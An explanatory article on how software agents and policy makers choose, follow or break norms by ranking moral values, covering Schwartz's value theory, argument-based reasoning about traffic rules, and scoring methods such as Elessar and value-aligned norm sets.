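# Choosing norms by moral values: how agents weigh values when they decide which norms to adopt

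## What does it mean to choose a norm by one's values?

Choosing norms by moral values means deciding which rules of conduct to follow, or to set for others, based on which values each rule serves and how much those values matter. People do this informally whenever they argue that a law restricts freedom too much for the safety it provides. Researchers on multi-agent systems (groups of software agents, sometimes mixed with people, that act in a shared environment) have defined the idea formally and developed algorithms for it. They take much of their account of values from ethics and social psychology.

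At an airport border, for example, a country could permit everyone to cross freely or oblige everyone to show a passport, but it cannot do both, because free crossing rules out any demand on the traveller. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) links free crossing to the free movement of people and the passport check to safety. An authority that ranks free movement above safety then has a reason to open the border, while one that ranks safety higher has a reason to check passports. The two authorities can choose differently even if they agree on everything else, including forecasts about crime and queues and which rule serves which value.

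### Values, norms and the link between them

A value is an abstract standard, such as security or benevolence, by which people judge actions and outcomes better or worse. Scholars disagree about what kind of thing a value is. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) presents ten definitions, which variously describe values as beliefs, conceptions, principles or convictions. The psychologist Kurt Lewin held that values such as fairness guide what people do but are not goals they try to reach. The dispute matters little for norm choice, since most of the definitions agree that values guide behaviour by marking some actions or outcomes as desirable.

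A norm is a rule that obliges, permits or prohibits an action in stated circumstances. Serramia and colleagues write it as ⟨φ, θ(ρ, a)⟩, where φ is the condition under which the norm applies, ρ is the role of the agents it addresses, a is the action, and θ is obligation, permission or prohibition. The passport rule becomes ⟨∅, Obl(all, show_passport)⟩. The empty set means that the rule has no special condition, and "all" means that it addresses every traveller. A rule requiring only foreign visitors to complete a customs form would have the same structure, with foreign visitors as the role.

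A value system is a set of values with an order, or weights, showing how much each value matters. The 2020 border paper uses a ranking in which, for any two values, either one matters more or both matter equally. This is demanding because someone has to be able to compare every pair. The earlier *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) uses a society that has only partial preferences over its values.

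A norm promotes a value if it serves that value, and demotes the value if it works against it. One norm can promote one value and demote another. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Value-aligned AI*, give the example of a rule that requires a senior official to report their meetings, which promotes transparency but demotes security. Deciding whether to have such a rule requires ranking the values involved, not just listing them.

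Values are more abstract than norms. Obedience and honesty, for example, may matter at work, at school, in sport or in politics, and with family or strangers, whereas norms usually concern specific actions, objects or situations (European Social Survey, 2023). *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) pairs the value of equality with the norm of disclosing one's sources. Equality bears on almost any decision, but the duty to disclose sources binds only people in particular roles, such as authors.

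A value is so general that it rarely picks out a single norm. At the border, safety supports both a rule that travellers show an identity card and a rule that they show a passport, and Serramia and colleagues treat the two as interchangeable. Communities that share a value can also adopt different norms because they interpret it differently. Osman and d'Inverno describe a mutual-aid community whose members volunteer help and ask for it through an app, and where fairness means that nobody asks for more help than they volunteer. A second community supports older people, who usually ask for help without volunteering. The first definition would count most of them as unfair, so this community defines fairness as an even division of work among the volunteers.

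This causes some trouble for the formal definitions, because the 2020 paper requires that two mutually exclusive norms never promote the same value. The border example meets this condition, since free crossing promotes only free movement and every check promotes only safety. The condition would fail if a decision maker had to choose between the two fairness rules for one community and saw that both could reasonably be called fair. She would first have to decide what fairness means in that community, and a ranking of values would not help her do that.

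### Schwartz's theory of basic values

A decision maker who wants to rank values needs a list of them, and much of the research takes its list from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, he defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He derives ten of them from three requirements that he thinks every human group has to meet: the needs of individuals as biological organisms, the demands of coordinated interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for instance, comes from the last two, because people who never restrain harmful impulses can't interact smoothly or keep a group together.

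| Value | What it aims at | Place on the circle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting for oneself; choosing, creating, exploring | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
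| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, of relationships and of oneself | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social expectations | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people with whom one is in frequent contact | Self-transcendence |
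| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. The table lists them in that order, so universalism, in the bottom row, is next to self-direction, in the top row, on the circle. (Conformity and tradition share one segment, with tradition on the outer edge.) Neighbouring values have similar motives. For example, achievement is compatible with power because a person who seeks personal success will often strengthen their social position too. Values far apart on the circle tend to conflict. Achievement can conflict with benevolence because seeking success for oneself can get in the way of helping others who need it, and stimulation can conflict with tradition because a taste for novelty undermines old customs.

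Two oppositions summarise the arrangement. The first is between openness to change (independence and new experience) and conservation (order, self-restriction and resistance to change). The second is between self-enhancement (the pursuit of one's own interests) and self-transcendence (concern for the interests of others). In a later summary, Schwartz (2022) holds that people everywhere experience both conflicts.

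Someone choosing norms can use the circle to predict roughly which values a norm will demote. A norm that promotes security, for example, will probably demote a value on the openness side, such as self-direction. The border example fits this, although "free movement of people" is not one of the ten values and self-direction is only the closest of them. The prediction is rough because the distances around the circle may be unequal. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) point out in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* that the values that appear exactly opposite are not necessarily the ones that conflict most.

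Schwartz's central empirical claim is that people share the same values and the same pattern of conflict among them, but differ in how important they consider each one. Psychologists measure that importance with questionnaires, and Schwartz reports evidence for the circular structure in samples from 67 nations. He concedes that nobody can test definitively whether the ten values cover everything. In the closest thing to such a test, researchers in 18 countries added items they thought the survey had missed in their own cultures. The added items correlated with the existing values as expected and revealed no eleventh value.

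Osman and d'Inverno accept the evidence that people share some fundamental values but do not build on a fixed list. They argue that new technologies and fields of application keep introducing new values, and they report from their own fieldwork that firefighters in Costa Rica hold categorically different values from firefighters in Catalonia. The two positions can be reconciled if the values on each group's list are local forms of fundamental values such as security and benevolence. But a decision maker drafting rules for a fire brigade may find the local list more useful, because its values relate more directly to the actions the rules will govern.

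In 2012 the list itself changed. Schwartz and colleagues went back to an idea from the original theory, that the circle is a continuum like the circle of colours and that any division of it into separate values is partly arbitrary. They divided it more finely, into 19 values:

- Self-direction splits into freedom of thought and freedom of action.
- Power splits into dominance over people and control of resources.
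- Security splits into personal security and the security of the wider society.
- Conformity splits into keeping formal rules and avoiding upset to other people.
- Benevolence splits into caring for the members of one's group and being dependable towards them.
- Universalism splits into concern for equality and justice, protection of nature, and tolerance.
- Stimulation, hedonism, achievement and tradition each stay whole, though with narrower definitions in some cases.
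- Two values join the list: face, which means keeping up one's public image and avoiding humiliation, and humility.

One of the findings behind the change came from an earlier study in Italy, Spain and Germany. Concern for the security of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has negative consequences in all three countries, but concern for one's own safety did not. A border authority therefore needs to know which kind of security its public ranks highly.

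To test the new list, the researchers gave 57 statements, three for each value, to 6,059 people in ten countries. The statistical analysis distinguished the 19 values and largely confirmed their predicted order around the circle. About two thirds of the participants were university students, and all the samples were convenience samples, meaning people the researchers could easily reach. The researchers considered these samples good enough because they were not trying to compare how countries rank the values. The study is therefore decent evidence about the structure of values, but not about how societies rank them.

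With this refinement, whoever sets up a value system for choosing norms also decides how finely to divide the values. The 19 values can be merged back into the ten or into the four broad groups, and Schwartz and colleagues let researchers choose the level that suits their purpose.

Some of Schwartz's ten values are not moral values in the ordinary sense. Power means status and control over others, and hedonism means one's own pleasure. Few people would call either a moral ideal, and the same is largely true of achievement and stimulation. Alverson notes in *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* that people tend to think of courage, loyalty and honesty when they hear the word "values", yet not all values are moral. Schwartz wanted to describe what motivates people, so he needed to include power. Papers on norm selection, by contrast, speak of moral values throughout, and Serramia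 and colleagues define them as principles that a society deems valuable. If a decision maker takes Schwartz's ten as her moral values, a society that ranks power first will get norms that serve power, and the method will rate them as well aligned whether or not such a ranking could justify them.

### Adopting a norm and enacting one

Writers on norm selection have two decisions in mind. An individual adopts a norm when she takes it as a guide to her own conduct, and she may also decide whether to obey or break a norm already in force. A decision maker enacts a norm when she puts it in force for other people.

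An individual consults her own ranking of values, usually about one norm at a time. The decision maker in *Value-aligned AI* acts as a policy maker and uses a whole society's ranking. Serramia and colleagues make the strong assumption that she can list the candidate norms, each acceptable on its own, and can say how the norms relate to each other, which values each one promotes or demotes, and how the society ranks those values.

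She also has to choose a norm set, meaning the norms that are to be in force together, and some norms do not belong together. The full border example has seven candidates:

1. Everyone may cross freely.
2. Everyone must show an identity card.
3. Everyone must show a passport.
4. Everyone must pass a security check.
5. Everyone must fill in a customs form.
6. Foreign travellers must fill in a customs form.
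7. Local travellers must fill in a customs form.

Free crossing conflicts with all the other norms. The identity card and the passport do the same job, so one is enough. The customs form for everyone makes the separate forms for foreigners and locals redundant, and those two together are equivalent to it. A sound norm set contains no two norms that conflict and none that another makes redundant. Seven candidates give 128 possible sets, but only 25 are sound by the paper's definition, including the empty set. An authority that puts safety first could enact the security check, the customs form for everyone and one of the two documents. An authority that puts free movement first is left with only free crossing. The value alignment of a norm or norm set is how well it serves a given value system.

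The reasons for following a norm can differ from the reasons for enacting it. A traveller who ranks free movement above safety may still show his passport because he wants to catch his flight. The official who drafted the rule may think the checks pointless but have enacted them because the public ranks safety first. Evidence about how one person weighs values before acting therefore does not directly show how to design rules for a population, since those rules also bind people who rank the values in the opposite order.

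### Norms that nobody chose for their values

Many norms are not chosen on the basis of values. Serramia and colleagues distinguish norm selection from research on norm emergence, in which norms arise within a society of agents as they interact. Norm selection also differs from norm synthesis, in which an outside observer derives norms from what agents do and how their encounters turn out. Neither emergence nor synthesis requires anyone to rank values.

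Human norms often persist in a similar way. Dönmez and Falenska trace them to socialisation, coordination and sanctions, drawing on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. On her account, people follow a norm because they expect others to follow it and believe that others expect the same of them, and the prospect of approval or disapproval sustains the norm. The chapter *Culture and Social Behavior* reports that people generally conform to the norms of their groups. It also cites Pertti Pelto's distinction between loose cultures, which tolerate deviance, and tight ones, which punish it severely. In a tight culture, fear of punishment might account for most of the compliance an observer sees.

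A norm that spread by imitation can still serve a value without having been chosen for it. The IPBES glossary entry *norms*, from the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, describes norms in general as supporting a society's underlying values. One way to test whether a norm was chosen for a value is to imagine reversing the ranking of the values and see whether the norm changes. The border authority would switch from passports to free crossing, while a traveller who queues on the left because everyone else does would keep doing so.

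Conformity makes the test harder to apply because it is one of Schwartz's ten values, so someone who obeys a norm because others expect it may be acting on a value she ranks highly. Conformity and benevolence can both lead people to cooperate, but Schwartz separates them by motive. A benevolent person has an internal reason to cooperate, while a conforming person does it to avoid bad outcomes for herself. Conformity therefore explains why a person follows whatever norm her group has, but it gives her no reason to prefer one norm to another before the group has settled on one. For example, a border authority that ranked conformity highest would still have no basis for deciding whether to ask for passports.

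## How does a single agent decide whether to follow a norm or break it?

An agent can follow an existing norm or break it, and there may be several ways to break it. Designers of multi-agent systems often settle the matter in advance by removing the forbidden action from the agent's options, or by programming in the rule with a penalty for breaking it. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, argue that neither method copes with situations the designer did not foresee. They use the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a park that bans vehicles. Bollards at the gate would protect people in the park, but they would also block an ambulance coming for someone who has had a heart attack. A fine would leave the gate open but discourage the ambulance driver. An agent that knew the ban was meant to keep people safe could work out that the ambulance should go in.

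Bench-Capon and Modgil propose that agents use value-based practical reasoning. The agent builds arguments for and against each action open to it. Each argument appeals to a value, and the agent's ranking of values determines which arguments it accepts.

### Arguments for and against an action

Suppose that a driver in Britain, where the law requires her to keep left, finds a parked car blocking her lane while another car approaches in the opposite lane. She reasons in five steps:

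1. She lists the states the situation could be in, such as "lane blocked, no collision".
2. She lists the joint actions possible in each state. A joint action combines one action by each person involved, because whether pulling out causes a crash depends on what the other driver does at the same moment. A function τ gives the state τ(q, j) that follows when the people in state q perform the joint action j.
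3. She labels each change of state with its effect on each value. The label δ(q, q′, v) is + if the change from q to q′ promotes the value v, − if it demotes v, and = if it makes no difference.
4. She works out which state she is in and what the other driver will probably do.
5. She builds arguments from the labelled model and uses her ranking of values to choose among them.

*Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2007) gives the arguments a fixed form: in circumstances R, the agent should do action A, because it leads to circumstances S, in which goal G holds, and this promotes value V. The form extends an earlier one by the philosopher Douglas Walton. The driver might argue that, since a parked car blocks her lane (R), she should pull out (A), because she will then be in the right-hand lane (S) and clear of the obstruction (G),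 which promotes progress (V). In the model, she has an argument for doing her part of j in state q if τ(q, j) = q′, some proposition is false in q and true in q′, and δ(q, q′, v) = + for one of her values v. A negative version gives reasons against an action that would demote a value.

An argument of this form holds until someone raises a doubt the agent cannot answer. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list 17 such doubts, which they call critical questions, and sort them by the stage of reasoning where they arise.

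| Stage | Critical questions |
| --- | --- |
| Formulating the problem (8) | Are the circumstances possible? Is the action possible? Are its consequences possible? Can anyone realise the goal? Does the action have the stated consequences? Do they include the goal? Does the goal promote the value? Is the value a legitimate one? |
| Establishing the facts (2) | Are the circumstances as the agent believes? Will the other agents do their part of the joint action? |
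| Selecting the action (7) | Is there another way to bring about the same consequences? The same goal? The same value? Does the action have a side effect that demotes the value? One that demotes a different value? Does it also promote a different value? Does it rule out another action that would promote a different value? |

Atkinson and Bench-Capon added the seventeenth question, about other agents, when they rewrote the scheme in terms of joint actions. It is the most urgent question for the driver, because her argument for pulling out fails if the approaching car keeps coming.

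Two people can find where they disagree by sorting the questions. If the driver and her passenger share a model and agree on the facts, they will generate the same arguments, so any remaining dispute is about how to rank the values.

The agent's ranking of values determines which attacks between arguments succeed. One argument attacks another when they can't both be accepted, as with "pull out, to make progress" and "don't pull out, because you risk a collision". The attack succeeds unless the agent ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. If a driver puts safety first, the argument about the collision defeats the argument about progress, and the attack in the other direction fails. If she puts progress first, the reverse happens. If she ranks the two equally, both attacks succeed and the ranking doesn't settle what she should do. Bench-Capon and Modgil call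 a ranking of values an audience, a term they take from the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, because whether an argument persuades people can depend on how they rank values.

### When may a driver leave her lane?

Bench-Capon and Modgil work through the case of the parked car. Both drivers can still stop safely, and each has five options: continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement. That makes 25 joint actions. The values are the progress and safety of each driver and the safety of any pedestrians.

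| What the driver does | What the other driver does | Values demoted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continues or slows down | Anything | Her own progress and safety, because she hits the parked car |
| Stops | Anything | Her own progress |
| Changes lane | Stops | The other driver's progress |
| Changes lane | Continues or slows down | The progress and safety of both, in a head-on collision |
| Changes lane | Changes lane | The other driver's progress and safety |
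| Changes lane | Mounts the pavement | Possibly the pedestrians' safety |
| Mounts the pavement | Anything | Possibly the pedestrians' safety |

The law on keeping left is meant to prevent collisions, and so serve both progress and safety. In this case, every way of obeying it demotes at least one of those values for the driver, which is why she considers breaking it. She should stop if she ranks safety above progress, and change lane if she ranks progress first and is reckless enough to rely on the other driver to brake.

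If nobody is coming the other way, the driver can change lane to get past the parked car without reducing safety. She should therefore break the rule whether she ranks safety or keeping moving first, since the ranking affects her decision only when the two values conflict. She can use the same values to choose how to break it. Mounting the pavement would also get her past the car, but it might injure a pedestrian and has no advantage over changing lane.

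The result is more troubling if the approaching car is too close to stop. Changing lane would cause a crash. This demotes progress as well as safety, so even a driver who puts progress first has no good argument for it. But if she ranks her own progress above pedestrians' safety, she now has an argument for driving along the pavement.

Stopping looks worse in this analysis than it is on a real road, where the driver would wait a few seconds for the other car to pass, because the original scheme considers only the state that immediately follows an action. Atkinson and Bench-Capon set out to remove this limit in *Taking the Long View*. Bench-Capon and Modgil's own list of reasons for an action includes that it can enable a value to be promoted on the next move. The driver can use that reason to argue for stopping now and changing lane once the road is clear, which still breaks the rule but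 at a safer moment.

The law has no weight of its own in the example. Crossing into the right-hand lane counts against the driver only if it slows or endangers somebody, so a driver who thinks breaking the law is bad in itself would have to add lawfulness to the list of values. Oren's *Argument Schemes for Normative Practical Reasoning* represents obligations, prohibitions and violations directly, so a norm can itself give rise to arguments, as the agent's goals do.

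An agent can reuse its decision whenever it meets another parked car. Bench-Capon and Modgil follow the philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that sensible people think hard about a moral problem once and then apply the answer to later cases as a simple principle. For the driver, "you may cross into an empty lane to pass an obstruction" becomes an exception to the rule to keep left.

### Values that become urgent when neglected

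The driver's ranking stays the same throughout, but people's priorities can change. Someone who is trying to lose weight may still eat cake on his birthday. *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) presents an agent whose priorities change as it serves some values and neglects others.

Each value v has a target T(v), which stays constant, and a current state S(v), which measures how well satisfied the value is at the moment. The programmer marks each plan with its effects on the values. When the agent carries out the plan it adds those effects to S(v), and S(v) then decays with time until something serves the value again. Cranefield and colleagues leave the rate and shape of the decay open. The current importance of a value is

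CI(v) = sal(v, g) × (max{T(v) − S(v), 0})²

where sal(v, g) is the salience of the value, meaning how relevant it is to the goal g. A value at or above its target has no current importance, and doubling the shortfall multiplies the importance by four. The agent adds up the importance of all the values and chooses the plan that makes the total as small as possible.

In the example, a robot orders and serves a meal for an elderly person. It can defrost a ready meal, make toast, or order pizza from a local firm or from a cheaper but less sustainable multinational. The relevant values are the user's desires, health, wealth and sustainability. All have equal salience and a target of 100, and they start at 110, 50, 80 and 20 respectively. The table gives each meal's effects and the formula's total, where lower is better.

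| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| Multinational's pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |

The fractions for the local pizza are averages, because the robot walks to the shop in good weather and drives in bad. Cranefield and colleagues report that their program chose the local pizza, but the formula and numbers they print clearly favour the frozen meal. The user's desires are already above target here, so the pizza's main advantage adds nothing to its score. Either the program used a setting that the paper leaves out or the reported result is a mistake. The other results are easier to believe: the program chose the frozen meal when all four values were equally important, the multinational's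 pizza when wealth mattered somewhat more and sustainability not at all, and toast when wealth overrode everything else.

Neglecting a value can reverse the agent's choice. Suppose the robot has served sensible food for weeks, so that desire has fallen to 40 while the other three values are at their targets. By the same formula, the multinational's pizza now wins with the lowest score, 1,750, compared with 2,009 for the local pizza and 2,549 for the frozen meal. The robot would therefore break a dietary rule it had followed every day, although its targets had not changed.

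Tzeng and Dignum (2025) argue in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that people often compromise on a value in the short term and return to it later, and that an agent with fixed preferences cannot adapt to these changes. One of their examples is an employee who values honesty but agrees to withhold some information from a client during negotiations.

The birthday cake example is harmless, but the design suits moral norms less well. A value above its target has no importance, so the agent can act against it without penalty until it falls back to the target. If honesty were one of the values, an agent with a long record of telling the truth could tell a few lies without penalty. Someone designing an agent to keep promises or protect privacy would need to add a limit that past good behaviour cannot relax.

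### Counting the values of everyone affected

The meal robot weighs one user's values, but many norms exist to protect other people. In *Elessar*, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020) designed a framework for personal agents that takes those people into account. They also object to Cranefield and colleagues' choice to leave norms out of the model, arguing that an agent without norms would need a complete understanding of values to act correctly.

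The running example is a phone app that decides with whom to share its user's location. Frank, a student, has promised his mother Grace that she will always know where he is when he is away from home. He is in Times Square with his uncle Harold, who cares a great deal about privacy and has forbidden Frank to share his location publicly. The app can share the location with everyone, with common friends or with Grace alone.

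For each action the app estimates how far it serves each value of each person, taking into account whether the action complies with the norms and what sanctions might follow. It then proceeds in three steps:

1. It calculates the loss on each value. If w is the weight a person gives the value, f is how well the action serves it, and f⁺ and f⁻ are the best and worst figures that any of the actions achieves, the loss is w × (f⁺ − f) / (f⁺ − f⁻). A value that all the actions serve equally well counts as zero.
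2. It records two figures for each action, the total loss over all the values and the largest loss on any single value.
3. It rescales both figures to run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) and combines them as k × total + (1 − k) × largest. The action with the lowest score wins.

The method adapts VIKOR, an existing technique for decisions with several criteria. Ajmeri and colleagues include the largest loss for the sake of fairness, following the philosopher John Rawls, whose maximin principle favours the arrangement in which the worst-off do best. In the example, Harold's privacy has a weight of 4, Frank's pleasure and social recognition have a weight of 2 each, every other value has a weight of 1, and k is 0.5.

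| Share with | Frank's losses | Harold's losses | Total | Largest single loss | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

The app shares with Grace alone, which satisfies both Frank's promise and Harold's prohibition. This result depends on Harold's values, since the app would share with everyone if the weight of his privacy were 1 instead of 4. It also depends on k. Sharing with everyone has the smallest total loss, and the app would choose it if k were above 0.75.

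The app also has a threshold that reflects the user's attitude to risk. If the best action leads by less than the threshold, the app may choose any action whose score is close enough, unless the best action comes first on both the total and the largest loss. Here the lead is 0.33, so with a higher threshold the app could share with everyone and break Harold's prohibition.

The app in this example is fair between values, which isn't quite what Rawls had in mind. Frank loses 5 when only Grace gets the location, more than Harold loses under any policy, but his loss is spread over three values, with no more than 2 on any one. If the app added up each person's losses before looking for the largest, sharing with Grace alone would come out worst. One could still defend the app's choice by arguing that Harold's privacy matters more than several small pleasures of Frank's, but that judgement does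 not follow from maximin.

Ajmeri and colleagues tested Elessar in a simulation. They first asked 58 university students whom they would tell about their location in eight situations, such as studying in a library, being caught in a hurricane or visiting a drug rehabilitation centre. They then created 580 agents, each with one student's preferences, and let them move between the eight places at random for 2,000 steps, in three runs. They calculated an agent's experience of a decision as a weighted sum over its values, which was highest when the decision matched the agent's preferred policy. They compared Elessar with three simpler strategies: following only the phone owner's preferences, taking the most restrictive policy that emerged from the users' preferences, and taking the most common one.

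| Strategy | Average experience | Worst individual experience | Fairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Owner's preferences only | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive policy | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Most common policy | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Fairness here is the inverse of the gap between the best-off and worst-off agents over a period. Elessar improves average experience by only about 2 per cent over the most common policy, but it halves the loss for the agent with the worst experience. The researchers repeated the test in societies where most agents were cautious about privacy, where most judged case by case and where most were relaxed about it. Elessar had the best worst-case experience and the highest fairness each time, though among the relaxed agents the most common policy had a slightly higher average (1.387 against 1.383). The most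 restrictive policy had the lowest average even among the cautious agents. Refusing to share protects privacy, but a person in a hurricane may want everyone to know where she is.

These results are decent evidence that the method works as its designers intended. They are weaker evidence that people would like it, because the researchers themselves chose the numbers that represent experience, and both Elessar's decisions and the scores depend on how well an action serves the users' values. The comparison also leaves out the most obvious alternative, an agent that always obeys the applicable norms, so the simulation doesn't show whether agents do better by sometimes breaking norms for the sake of values.

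In later work from the same group, *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) point out that relying on a single ethical principle can lead to unintuitive results. They present PriENE, a method that combines several principles as agents learn to behave prosocially. Combining principles reduces the faults of each, but the principles can conflict.

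### What do values add to a calculation of costs and sanctions?

On the simplest economic account, an agent breaks a norm when the benefit exceeds the sanction multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The driver behind the parked car would compare the time she would save with the expected fine. A car in the other lane wouldn't change her decision unless she also considered the risk of a collision. A sensible driver would consider it, and if she includes injuries to other people, she is already considering the safety that the law is meant to protect.

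A broad enough cost-benefit calculation can therefore include everything a value-based agent considers. The meal robot and Elessar both use this kind of calculation, with salience or weights determining how much each value counts. They improve on the simple account by counting more of what matters, including, in Elessar, what matters to other people.

People also seem to consider more than their own gains. Bench-Capon and Modgil cite reviews of the Dictator Game and the Ultimatum Game, in which one player decides or proposes how to split a sum of money with another. People did not behave as purely self-interested players would in any of the studies. This is a reason to reject the version of the calculation that counts only an agent's own gains, but not a reason to prefer ranking values to assigning them numbers.

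The argument-based method differs more, because it doesn't need numerical weights for values. The driver has to say that safety matters more than progress, but not how many minutes a broken leg is worth. The method also separates facts, effects on values and priorities, so a passenger can challenge any of them. However, it ignores how much an action affects each value. When an action affects several values, Bench-Capon and Modgil consider only the one the agent ranks highest. Every car journey carries some risk, so a driver who always put safety first would have an argument for staying at home. Bench-Capon and Modgil acknowledge that handling degrees of promotion needs further work. For a driver who doesn't know what the approaching car will do, they suggest either adding arguments about the other driver's likely behaviour or calculating expected value, which would require numerical weights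 again.

### Can an agent excuse any violation?

The driver who would take the pavement illustrates a more serious objection. If agents may rank values as they like, some ranking will excuse almost any violation, and a norm that an agent can always justify breaking gives other people no protection.

How an agent ranks its values can't change the facts. The driver may claim that the pavement was empty, or that the other car was bound to stop, but either claim can be challenged with critical questions and may be false.

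Bench-Capon and Modgil also deny that every ranking is acceptable. They think morality may fix only part of the ranking, which leaves room for reasonable people and societies to differ. They illustrate this with a version of Aesop's fable in which the ant has promised to pay the grasshopper in food for singing all summer. If the harvest fails and the ant would starve by paying, either choice is defensible, and they quote Thomas Aquinas's view that a person in urgent need may take what belongs to another. If the ant has food to spare, no acceptable ranking lets him refuse to pay. They also draw on an earlier account of moral behaviour by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, under which an agent must not put a lesser value of its own above a more important value of someone else's. This rules out the behaviour of the driver on the pavement, who puts her own progress above other people's safety.

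This reply seems right, but it puts the restriction on excuses in the ranking and doesn't change the method of reasoning. An agent with a bad ranking will reason correctly to a bad action, so it matters a great deal who decides which rankings are acceptable and on what grounds.

Even an agent with an acceptable ranking of values can still find excuses for breaking a norm, because it also has to decide which actions promote which values. Tzeng and Dignum describe two people who both appeal to the good of the community. One defends a polluting factory because it brings jobs, and the other opposes it because of the pollution. An agent that wanted to break an environmental rule could adopt the first person's view without changing its ranking. *States, goals and values*, a later development of Atkinson and Bench-Capon's scheme, allows agents to record that they differ over what counts as fulfilling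 a value, but this helps only if someone other than the agent examines the record.

*Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, a simulation study by Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), presents Exanna, a framework in which an agent considers its own values and those of others when it gives reasons for its actions, and the agents that hear the reasons consider values in judging them. The researchers report that agents that explained themselves, especially when they deviated from a norm, resolved more conflicts and had better social experiences, with more privacy and flexibility. An agent whose excuse depends on a self-serving ranking of values should have trouble persuading listeners who rank them differently, though listeners who share the ranking would probably accept the excuse.

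## How can a set of norms be scored against ranked values?

A driver who meets a parked car can weigh her values on the spot. Someone who makes the rules for a whole population has to weigh them in advance, and for many possible norms at once. Serramia and colleagues set out a method for this in 2018, but the decision maker had to supply a number for how far each norm supports each value, with little guidance on where the number should come from. Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, derived the number from judgements about the actions that norms regulate. The completed method has five steps:

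1. Judge how praiseworthy it is, under each value, to do each action and to skip it.
2. Turn these judgements into a figure for how far each norm promotes or demotes each value.
3. Turn the ranking of values into weights.
4. Multiply and add, which gives each norm an overall score.
5. Find the sound norm set with the highest total.

The running example is a game in which agents walk to a destination and find litter in their way. An agent can kick the litter aside, which is quick but may obstruct or hurt somebody else, or carry it to a bin, which takes time. The values are civility and timeliness. Serramia and colleagues treat timeliness as a form of Schwartz's achievement. The decision maker considers three norms: permitting agents to kick litter aside, obliging them to clean up litter in their way, and obliging them to clean up all the litter they see.

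### From judgements about actions to scores for norms

Each value v comes with two functions. The number α⁺(a) measures how praiseworthy it is to do action a, and α⁻(a) measures how praiseworthy it is not to do it. Both run from −1 (wholly blameworthy) to 1 (wholly praiseworthy), with 0 for neutral. The only restriction is that α⁺(a) × α⁻(a) ≤ 0, so a value can't praise both doing and skipping the same action, or blame both. These are the judgements in the litter example:

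| Action | Civility: doing it | Civility: skipping it | Timeliness: doing it | Timeliness: skipping it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean litter in one's way | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean all litter one sees | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Kick litter aside | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The two numbers are independent, so α⁻ need not be the opposite of α⁺. For example, cleaning up litter is civil, but walking past it is not uncivil, because the litter doesn't belong to the agent. The judgements also depend on the circumstances. *Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramia Amoros, 2021), the doctoral thesis of the papers' lead author, gives the example of smoking, which is worse for public health in a hospital than at home.

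The second step takes account of whether the norm obliges, permits or prohibits the action. Serramia and colleagues first list what any reasonable formula should do. If an action is neutral to a value, so is every norm about it. If doing the action is praiseworthy, then obliging or permitting it should not demote the value and prohibiting it should not promote the value. For a blameworthy action the signs are reversed, and obliging it must be at least as bad as permitting it. They then propose the simplest formula that meets these conditions, in which π(v, n) is the degree to which norm n promotes value v:

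- if n obliges a: π(v, n) = (α⁺(a) − α⁻(a)) / 2
- if n permits a: π(v, n) = ε × (α⁺(a) − α⁻(a)) / 2
- if n prohibits a: π(v, n) = (α⁻(a) − α⁺(a)) / 2

Dividing by two keeps the result between −1 and 1. The obligation to clean litter in one's way scores (0.8 − 0) / 2 = 0.4 for civility and (−0.5 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.5 for timeliness. The decision maker chooses ε, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a permission counts compared with an obligation. At 0, permissions don't affect the score, and at 1, permitting an action scores the same as obliging it. The litter example uses ε = 1.

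To turn the ranking into weights, the method gives the lowest value a weight of 1 and each higher value one more than the sum of the weights at all the levels below it. A ranking of four values without ties therefore has the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1. Values that rank equally get the same weight. If r(v) is the weight of value v, the value alignment of a norm set Ω is

va(Ω) = Σ π(v, n) × r(v), summed over every norm n in Ω and every value v.

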